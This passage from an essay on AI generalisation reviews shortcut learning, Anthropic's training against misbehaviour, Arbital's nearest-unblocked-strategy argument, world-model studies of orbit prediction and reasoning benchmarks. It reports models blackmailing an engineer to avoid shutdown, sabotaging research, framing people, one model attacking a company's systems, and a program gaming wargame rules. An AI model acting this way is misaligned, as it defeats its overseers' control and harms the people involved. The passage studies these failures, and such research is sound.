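In another experiment, Alavi added eight artificial cues, such as a coloured border, to pictures of cats and dogs. Repairing the network's reliance on four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. Accuracy didn't improve for any of the 15 combinations of those other four. Alavi made the cues independent of one another, so the result doesn't show how often natural shortcuts are linked. But the network relied on all eight because training tends to use whatever predicts the answer. Failures can therefore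 share a cause in the training method and still need separate repairs, if each repair removes only one of that method's effects.

A patch can also introduce new errors. Alavi removed the background shortcut by training on edited pictures with new backgrounds. When 5% of the edits also replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label, accuracy on the worst-performing group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

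Training can sometimes improve a model without anyone identifying which shortcut causes its failures. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, training on all twelve available kinds of rewritten sentences gave 64.7% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for the best selection of those kinds and 59.0% for ordinary training.

### Teaching a model the reasons

Anthropic's experiments compare a narrow repair with broader ones. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this. Most of their experiments used two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. For Sonnet 4, they averaged the misbehaviour rate over three tests, in which the model could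 blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

They first tried the obvious patch. They had Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas like those in the tests, and trained the model on about 10,000 responses that avoided the harmful action. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

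The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice. These were much less like the tests, because the model had nothing to gain and no action to take. Yet they reduced misbehaviour just as much, with 3 million tokens (pieces of words) instead of 85 million.

The two approaches differed more on a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Released models showed a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first released model to benefit from the newer methods.

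Training on test-like cases also removes the failure from the test, so developers can no longer use the test to detect similar failures elsewhere.

In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no repair. Evidently the repair required good reasons in the answers as well as a change in the kind of situation.

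Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In one experiment, this training lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

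They think the original failure came from a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, so in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on expectations about AI characters that it had learned from ordinary text. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which is one sign of this. If they are right, these expectations are a common cause that can be acted on, because changing them with unrelated stories reduced several kinds of misbehaviour.

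The evidence is limited because the researchers tested their own company's models on a finite set of scenarios, and they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. They used the methods on every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. That presumably includes Claude Opus 4.7, which later attacked a real company's systems during a security test, so the broader training evidently did not cover everything.

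Lindsey (2026), from the same company, is less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues report the methods that worked best after many attempts, some of which generalised poorly, while Lindsey describes what often happens. Lindsey's team now studies models' internal activity partly to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Knowing those causes could help developers choose a repair before they see which failures it removes.

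Narrower repairs can also carry over to other cases of the same type of failure. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026), Claude worked separately on ten problems, including deception and excessive flattery. It found improvements for all ten, and the best methods also worked on larger models and on tests Claude had not seen. However, Anthropic's summary gives no figures for whether repairing one problem reduced the other nine, and the company did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

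These results look much better than those from Go, but the tests were easier in that no attacker trained against the repaired models. KataGo, too, could beat any fixed adversary after enough practice, and the weakness reappeared only when the adversary resumed training. Good scores on unseen tests show that a repair works on more than the examples used to make it, but not that it would withstand a search for the remaining failures.

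### When a blocked failure returns in another form

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, explains why patching may fail when a system searches for the highest-scoring plan. If developers forbid that plan, the next-best one may be almost the same, changed just enough to escape the ban.

Suppose a program scores plans by how happy they make people. Giving people heroin scores 100, giving them cocaine 98 and telling them jokes 20. The programmers subtract 100 points from any plan that involves heroin, and the program switches to cocaine. In Arbital's version of the story, the programmers then ban all known drugs, and the program starts to design a new one. After further bans, it considers paying humans to administer heroin, then running an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it. Each patch seems to work until the program becomes capable enough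 to find another option.

A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, another LessWrong post, quotes Douglas Lenat's account of a similar case from the early 1980s, when his program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep some of its tonnage behind the lines as fuel ships. Eurisko used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships from the front. The organisers changed the rules to prevent instant swaps, but by Lenat's account the changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one new design, a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not slow the fleet down.

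According to Arbital, the problem should recur when the system is searching for something that the blocked plan would achieve, there are too many similar plans to list, and the developers can't specify exactly what they want. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can safely forbid the centre square, because the other eight are easy to check. A chess program doesn't need endless patches to identify winning final positions, because the rules define them exactly.

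These conditions help explain the Go results, in which an attacker searched for a way around each patch. Early passing is a single action that a programmer can define precisely, so one rule could stop the trick completely. But dangerous rings come in too many shapes to list, and attackers kept finding new ones close to those KataGo had learned to handle.

The argument doesn't apply to most ordinary errors. An image classifier that misses a bus in snow gains nothing by missing it. It may still miss buses in sleet after a patch, but only because the patch was too narrow. Nor does anyone choose snow or overturned trailers to exploit a car's weaknesses. The Go results therefore probably overstate how hard it is to patch a system against natural surprises, though not against people or programs that are trying to exploit it.

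In the discussion below the Arbital article, a commenter accepts the argument but thinks it applies only to systems that maximise a fixed goal subject to a list of exceptions, and that sensible developers wouldn't build one. The reply is that advanced systems will probably search a wide range of options for the best one anyway. Arbital recommends restricting a system to approved kinds of plan instead of forbidding bad ones. This avoids the endless list of bans, but such a system could do little in a situation nobody had foreseen.

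*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests using the patches as examples. If a cleaning robot receives separate bans on breaking white, blue and red vases, it might infer that it shouldn't break any vases. One commenter says a general ban is simpler than a list of colours, so a learner that prefers simple rules should find it. Another replies that this fails when the wrong rule is the simpler one. KataGo's training is a discouraging test of the idea, since many examples of rings did not teach it a rule that covered new ones. Kutasov and colleagues used advice that included the reasons, so the model did not have to infer them from a list of forbidden actions.

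### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could settle much of this question by comparing different repairs of the same system. They would first sort its known failures into families and publish the list before making any repair. For a Go program, the families might be rings, ladders and needless gifts of stones. The researchers would then give three copies of the system the same amount of extra training. The first copy would practise only on rings. The second would receive a repair, such as games against varied opponents, aimed at a suspected common cause. The third would receive more ordinary training, to show how much errors fall from general improvement alone.

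All three copies would then face new rings, the other families, and surprises devised by a separate team. Suppose the system mishandles 40% of the positions where it can give stones away, and that ordinary training reduces this to 36%, practice on rings to 35% and varied opponents to 15%. Practice on rings would then have lowered the error rate in this other family by only 1 percentage point more than ordinary training did, compared with 21 points more for varied opponents. If varied opponents also reduced errors on rings and ladders, and the result held for several separately trained systems, that would be good evidence of a common cause. If researchers tried many such repairs and none carried over to other families, separate causes would become more likely.

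Testing whether patching can work without a common cause requires a different measurement. New attackers would train against each copy with the same amount of computing, and the researchers would patch each weakness and repeat the process. If a successful attack took more resources each round until no attacker had enough, patching would have succeeded. If the resources needed levelled off while attackers still had enough, patching would never stop them. For natural surprises, the researchers would replace the attackers with a long random sample of real use and count the new failures after each round of patches.

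The existing studies each contain part of this experiment. Kutasov and colleagues compared several repairs on a separate audit but did not train attackers against the repaired models. Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers but did not measure whether training KataGo on rings made it less likely to give stones away.

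## Does accurate prediction mean a system has learned the general rule?

A system can predict very accurately without having learned the underlying rule. The best evidence comes from networks trained on simulated planetary orbits, which predicted positions almost perfectly but could not work out the force of gravity. Later experiments showed that design choices affect whether such a network encodes the force, and that the version that encodes it best is not the best predictor. Most of the networks in these experiments were small, so it is unclear how well the results apply to large general models.

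### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton then found the law of gravity, which explains the ellipses and applies to much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would also learn the law of gravity.

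Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of symbols. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of this data. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

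Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as G × m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples. It predicted the rest poorly.

They then trained it to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find the law its predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). Three of the five left out distance, although the true force falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. The force in those three could vary by less than a factor of two, whatever the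 masses. When a simple nearest-neighbour method received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function, so the search results don't mean that the network contained five laws of gravity. If that function follows no simple formula, the search will return whatever formula happens to fit each sample.

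The comparison was also somewhat unfair, because the nearest-neighbour method received the masses and the transformer saw only positions. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the transformer had little chance of inferring that mass from the orbit. It did receive two example forces from each test system, which would be enough to work out the product of the masses. But the missing masses don't explain the whole failure. In a further check, Vafa and colleagues used pairs of bodies with similar masses, so that both moved enough to reveal their masses. The search then made the force proportional to m₁/eʳ. That force falls by a factor of 2.7 between distances of 1 and 2, and by a factor of about 22,000 between 10 and 20, whereas an inverse-square force falls by a factor of 4 in both cases.

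### The inductive bias probe

A network might predict forces badly for reasons specific to that task. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*, which examines how a trained network extrapolates from a few new examples. If the network has learned a system's state, meaning whatever determines the system's future, it should easily learn other things that depend on that state.

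Their simplest case is a walker on a line of five positions who starts at position 1. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random, train a copy of the network on 100 sequences with these labels, and record its answers for other sequences. They repeat this 100 times with new random labels. In each repetition, a network that extrapolates by position will give both sequences the same answer.

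The probe's first score measures how consistently the copies give the same answer to sequences that end in the same state. A network that always answered 1 would get a perfect score on this measure, so a second score measures whether the copies give different answers to sequences that end in different states. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For the five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although every move it predicted was legal. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running memory after each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92, so the scores depend on the architecture.

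For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the new tasks were to compute simple functions of these. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. The original network only had to predict the next position. The theorems on world models guarantee nothing for that goal, so the network's failure doesn't contradict them.

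### Enough of the board to find a legal move

In the board game Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million games, each given only as a list of the names of the squares where players had moved. The transformer chose a legal next move 99.9% of the time.

Two boards can differ and still allow the same next moves. The transformer was worse at telling such boards apart, scoring 0.46, compared with 0.63 for boards that allow different moves. When the researchers trained another type of network, Mamba, to reconstruct the board, it often produced a board with some discs wrong but exactly the right legal moves. It had recovered enough of the board for the task it was trained on. The CoinRun agent had a similar gap because it never needed to represent the coin.

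Some of Vafa and colleagues' results suggest that these networks use the board as a basis for new tasks, although the researchers conclude that they don't. They trained the transformer on three new questions about the board and compared it with an otherwise identical transformer that hadn't been trained on any games.

| New question | Without earlier training on games | With earlier training on games |
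|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The transformer evidently learned something reusable from predicting moves. Yet on the probe, it was no better than the untrained transformer at treating identical boards alike (0.70 against 0.71), and worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84). A transformer can therefore score low on the probe and still have useful knowledge of the board.

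Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why the knowledge is partial. They trained their own Othello transformer and traced which parts of the training signal taught it about each square. Predicting the next move gave it no detectable direct signal about squares that didn't affect that move. It got an indirect signal about them because a disc that is irrelevant now may matter later, and because the network uses the same weights at every move. The transformer therefore represented these squares less reliably than the others, but better than chance.

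### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit failure to three design choices. One was the use of bins. The network starts with random numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had trained, a linear formula could recover a coordinate from these numbers with an R² of only 0.86. In a simpler one-dimensional task, the shortfall from a perfect map was proportional to

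V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of data. Halving the number of bins would cut the shortfall by a factor of 2.5, and doubling the data would cut it by 2.2. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without a good map can't calculate distances, let alone forces. They concede that the network might store a better map in a nonlinear form, which seems likely given how well it predicted positions.

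They replaced the bins with ordinary numbers, but then small errors built up when the network predicted from its own earlier predictions, until planets fell into the star or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network more robust. With the best amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than networks with bins did at every amount of data tested.

The network still didn't encode the force precisely until the researchers limited how much earlier input it could use. The table shows how well a linear formula could recover each quantity from the network's internal activity, measured by R².

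| Positions the network could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| Last 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

Newton's laws explain why two positions can be enough. If the time between positions is Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + Δt² × (acceleration).

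The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third adds the pull of the star. In this data Δt was 0.2 and the pull at a distance of 1 was 1, so the pull moves a planet at that distance 0.04 towards the star in each step. A network given only two positions has to get this correction right at every distance, so it has to calculate something very much like the force.

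A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them. Three exact positions are enough to determine an ellipse around a star whose location is known, and the rest help to average out noise. Liu and colleagues attribute the better predictions to this resistance to noise.

Training for accuracy can therefore favour the less general rule. A developer who chose between these networks by prediction error would pick the one that fits ellipses. If a collision then knocked a planet into a new orbit, the ellipse through its old positions would be wrong, and the network would predict wrongly until it had enough positions from the new orbit. A network that calculates forces could predict correctly again after two new positions. Unlike the shortcuts described earlier, such as recognising cows by grass, the ellipse is correct for every orbit in training, so more orbits of the same kind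 would never reveal the problem.

Liu and colleagues did not test such a case, and they present the advantage in unfamiliar situations as speculation. The rule their two-position network learned is also less general than Newton's. Every planet in their data orbits a star of the same mass. From two positions, the network can work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly the star pulls it. If the star were twice as heavy, the correction at a distance of 1 would be 0.08, but the network would still apply 0.04. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest, so a limit of two positions would not have worked. The limit worked for Liu and colleagues partly because they knew how much history their problem required.

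### A second orbit network

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained a separate transformer of almost the same size on 100,000 simulated orbits. They gave it 25 example forces per orbit and tested the direction of its predictions at 424 other points. The cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force averaged 0.337, equivalent to a constant error of about 70 degrees. The original failure therefore recurs in an independently trained network, although this one had far less data.

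The researchers also tried a version that receives positions relative to the star and learns to predict how its internal representation changes from one moment to the next. This raised the average cosine to 0.544, an angle of about 57 degrees. When they doubled the star's mass without further training, the cosine was 0.413, compared with 0.271 for the plain network. These figures come from a single pretraining run, and even the better version was far from pointing reliably at the star.

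They also checked whether forecasts conserved angular momentum, which stays constant along a real orbit. The results below are averages over three runs, and lower is better in both columns.

| Version | Error in position | Drift in angular momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Plain, also trained to predict angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Relative positions | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Relative positions, also trained on changes over time | 0.14 | 0.73 |
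| Relative positions, with added geometry of pairs of bodies | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The version with the most accurate forecasts did not conserve angular momentum best. When Christou and colleagues tested more elongated orbits, it also lost its lead to the version trained on changes over time. Individual runs varied a great deal, especially for the plain network, so the exact order of the versions is uncertain. Still, as with the results on ellipses and forces, the version that forecasts ordinary orbits best need not be the best on unusual ones.

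### Whether the network uses what researchers can read

Liu and colleagues used linear probes to read the force and the ellipse from the networks. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. In their data the force depends only on the planet's position, which the network receives as input, so the force might be readable as a by-product of some other calculation. Newton's formula makes this unlikely for the two-position network. Recovering the ellipse from the 100-position network is weaker evidence that the network uses it, because there are more ways to make the prediction from 100 positions.

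Simulated control tasks show that a probe can be misleading. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) gave a planning program the exact state of a cart with a pole attached, then added errors to its predictions of how that state would change. The program got worse at the task, but a probe could still read the state perfectly.

They also studied agents that had learned their own models of such tasks. Two kinds of agent, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could earn high rewards even when their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. The researchers then removed the parts of TD-MPC2 trained on rewards and had it plan with its internal model alone. For the agents that saw camera images, performance fell sharply on two of the three tasks. The removed parts had evidently compensated for the poor model, so the agents' high rewards did not prove that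 they had an accurate one.

A better test is to change the readable quantity inside the network and see whether its output changes accordingly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with an Othello transformer. When they altered its internal activity to change the colour of a disc on the readable board, it predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. According to *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), similar edits work in chess networks. This is good evidence that the networks use an internal board to choose moves. It is compatible with the weak results on Vafa and colleagues' probe, since a network can use a board for one task without relying on it when it learns another.

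*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) points out that some of an Othello board can be predicted from the list of moves without working out which discs have changed colour. The accuracy of a probe for Othello boards is therefore impressive only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy possible without that step.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the problem extends well beyond orbits and board games. Its *fractured entangled representation* hypothesis is that ordinary training tends to split one idea into several disconnected pieces and to mix together ideas that should be separate. For example, a network might count bricks and apples by different methods, and the kind of object might interfere with the counting.

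Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a former website where people bred pictures. Users chose their favourites from a set of 15, and the software altered and combined the small networks that had drawn them. Each network draws one picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour. One line of breeding produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rebuilt this network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, by gradient descent until it drew the same skull.

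Because the only input is a point in the picture, the researchers could also draw each internal unit's activity as a picture. Left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers of the evolved network and persisted, whereas the pictures from the trained network showed irregular patches, with symmetry appearing only in the final layer.

The researchers then changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how wide the mouth opened, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that matched no recognisable feature. Networks for a butterfly and an apple gave similar results, and a single weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side. The trained networks remained disorganised when the researchers used a more standard type of unit. The contrast also held for the skull when they changed many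 weights at once in random directions.

These experiments measured how two kinds of network represent three pictures and respond to changed weights, and the researchers judged most of the results by eye. It is a conjecture that large models are fractured in the same way and that this harms their ability to generalise, create and learn. The skull picture can't be used to test the claim about generalisation, because training covered the whole picture and left no unfamiliar inputs. Changing a weight shows how easily someone could adapt the network, not how the network handles a new situation.

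Later work suggests that gradient descent may not be the sole cause. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) changed each non-zero weight in turn and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. In the evolved networks, it did for 57–86% of the weights. In networks trained by gradient descent and then pruned with standard methods, the figure was 0%, but removing units that duplicated each other raised it to as much as 28%. The result also depended on the number of layers. However, the score only measures whether the object is preserved, so a weight that changes nothing counts as a success even if it controls no separate part.

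*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the breeding process with vision-language models instead of people. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but its parts did not correspond neatly to features such as eyes or a mouth.

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to get more regular internal patterns from gradient descent. The method trains a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and trains the first to be easy to compress as well as accurate. On the butterfly, this produced visibly more orderly units.

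They also tested whether the method helps a network learn a general rule, using division modulo 97. With ordinary training, a transformer fitted its training problems in under 1,000 steps but got almost no new problems right for tens of thousands more. By about 79,000 steps it solved nearly all of them, a delayed improvement known as *grokking*. With the second network added, it typically needed about a twelfth as many steps. This is the best evidence so far that orderly representations and general rules are linked, but it comes from one small arithmetic task, and the compression may also help in other ways.

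### From small networks to large ones

A network that only predicts orbits gains nothing from a law that also covers falling apples. There is reason to expect large general models to do better, because a model trained on many kinds of problem could learn more efficiently by using one rule for all of them. Kumar and colleagues consider this possibility, suggesting that a network trained to draw trillions of skulls might learn that skulls are symmetric, or might just become fractured in more places.

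Their evidence about language models is mostly anecdotal. In all three trials, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have learned a single method of counting, or it may have seen enough examples with animals to answer correctly without one. We can't tell which from its answers alone.

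They also cite an analysis of an Othello transformer that found narrow internal rules. One applied only if a player had just moved to A4 and discs already occupied B4 and C4. A collection of such rules can produce moves that are almost always legal, and even a board state that can be read from the transformer's internal activations, without any general rule for flipping discs.

Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the magnitude of the force at ten of them. The researchers told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun but called the force magnitudes only "outcomes". The models had to predict the remaining outcomes, and most of their answers were poor. Newton's law presumably appeared many times in their training data, so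 they probably failed to recognise that it applied. This differs from the failure of the orbit transformer, which had never been shown the law. The test was too small to show how common this failure to recognise the law is.

If every orbit in training is an ellipse, a larger network and more orbits would not necessarily make the model switch from ellipses to forces, because nothing in the data favors forces. Data on which the two rules make different predictions, such as orbits disturbed by collisions, would favor forces. Whether large models have learned more general rules may therefore depend more on the variety of their training data than on the amount.

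### Changing the force inside the network

The orbit experiments could be extended to test both whether a network uses a general rule and whether the rule helps. Researchers would train two kinds of network on stars of varied mass, one given only the last few positions and the other given a long history. They would select pairs that predict ordinary orbits equally well. In each network, they would find the internal activity from which a probe can read the force, then change that activity so that the probe's reading doubles. If the network uses the force, it should then predict that a planet at a distance of 1, in the units used by Liu and colleagues, moves an extra 0.04 towards the star in the next step. If the prediction doesn't change, the network isn't using the force that the probe reads.

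Both kinds of network would then face situations that neither had trained on, such as a planet knocked into a new orbit, a star heavier than any in training, and a star that suddenly loses half its mass. An engineer might see errors in these three situations as separate corner cases. If the networks that use the force did better in all three, and still did better with larger networks and more data, relying on ellipses would be a common cause of the errors. If large networks with a long history did equally well, the failures found so far would probably be a limitation of small networks. If using the force gave no advantage in either case, a network's failure to learn Newton's law would matter much less for unforeseen situations than the orbit experiments suggest.

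## Do stronger general models lose these failures?

Stronger models no longer show many of the failures that earlier tests exposed, and some of these failures disappeared within months. During 2026 the best models went from almost no success at unfamiliar games to a perfect score, and mathematicians using AI settled problems that had been open for decades. But models of the same generation still get some easy questions about pictures wrong every time. The cause of the gains is less clear. Developers can train a model for any kind of test they know about, so the gains may come from general ability or from practice on similar tasks.

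### Games without instructions

ARC is Chollet's test of how efficiently a system learns new skills. In its first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns one grid into the other. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaced these puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), each game in the preview version had 8 to 10 levels, and every new level added mechanics, so a player couldn't just repeat what had worked before.

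ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them. The test compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people needed, which penalises trying everything at random.

When the test appeared in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. The table shows how scores rose from July to November. The November figures come from two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

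| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 79% | no score given |

The two set-ups differ in what the model retains. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) explains that in July the standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions too. The other set-up keeps the reasoning and condenses long records. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game with these settings, although no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

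ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard set-up, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. When its reasoning was kept from move to move, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Most of its failures in the standard set-up therefore came from lost memory, not from an inability to learn new rules. None of the single-cause explanations covers such failures, which come from the software around the model. ARC Prize still reports both scores because it thinks a truly general system should manage with its own notes. Scores in the standard set-up have also risen steeply, so better software can't fully explain the improvement.

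GPT-6 Astra's play supports the view that coping with change takes a model of how the world works. It wrote down each game's mechanics as compact logical rules and used them to plan. In a maze game with guards, where it had access to a programming tool, it began with a pathfinding program, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened. In the set-up that keeps its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

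However, nobody removed these rules to see whether its play got worse. The games are also easier in some ways than most unforeseen situations. Their mechanics are deterministic, a wrong move harms nobody, and their novelty is clear from the start.

### Ability or practice

Scores on the older grid puzzles rose almost as sharply. *ARC-AGI-2* reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version in May 2025. By December, according to ARC Prize, the best competition entry had reached 24% and the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026.

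Three months after Opus 4.5's result, frontier models scored under 1% on the games, so skill at grid puzzles evidently hadn't carried over very far. But *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as deliberately "easy for humans, hard for AI". First scores are low partly because of that choice, and would be low even if the models' general ability had been growing.

The rapid rise in scores after each launch is ambiguous too. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that even a carefully built set of puzzles can become easier once developers target it with their training data. Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorising them, but developers can still generate thousands of other games of the same kind. For a model trained on those, the private games would be new examples from a familiar distribution, as drawings and paintings were for CLIP.

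One technique is harder to dismiss as practice. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes systems that do all their task-specific learning on the individual puzzle they are solving, and reports that these can outperform pretrained models. These systems adapt on the spot, although their builders knew what sort of puzzle to expect.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A high average can hide a few questions that a model always gets wrong. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues at Google, looks for these with 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variants that need the same skill, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The researchers kept an original only if at least three of four people solved it and at least one of five models got it wrong. They then asked each of 18 models every question six times.

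Their strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, 16 answers in all. If a model got a question right c times out of six, the chance that four of the six answers, picked at random, are all right is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from n. One mistake in six lowers this chance to 5/15, or a third. The family's score is the product of the chances for its four questions.

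The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, and all five could solve at least one question in every family. They averaged 86% on the strict measure, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries but by 29.4 points on the strict measure.

Individual volunteers working with pen and paper were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions that survived the selection. The best models are therefore more accurate on a single try than these volunteers, even though the questions are supposed to be easy for people. Nobody measured how consistently people answer repeats and variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

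The published scores also show two kinds of failure. A model gets some questions wrong on all four tries, which suggests a blind spot, and others wrong on only some tries.

| Model | Right on one try | Wrong on all four tries | Mixed results over four tries | Whole family right, four times each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 10.1% | 9.2% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 4.7% | 3.8% | 73.7% |
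| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 92.4% |

Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the inconsistency almost vanished but the blind spots did not shrink. About 2% of the questions, or 11 of the 544, still defeated the newer model every time. Some of these may be faulty questions, which would make up a growing share of the errors as models improve. Blind spots can shrink, though, and they fell by more than half between the two Claude models. (The Claude figures include some refusals to answer, which count as failures.)

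The remaining failures don't seem to have a single cause. Visual errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. In another 8%, the model answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had been changed. That looks like a shortcut, and the figure is a rare estimate of how often shortcuts cause ordinary errors. The shares are approximate because an AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, sorted the errors, and a second model agreed on the cause in 84% of cases.

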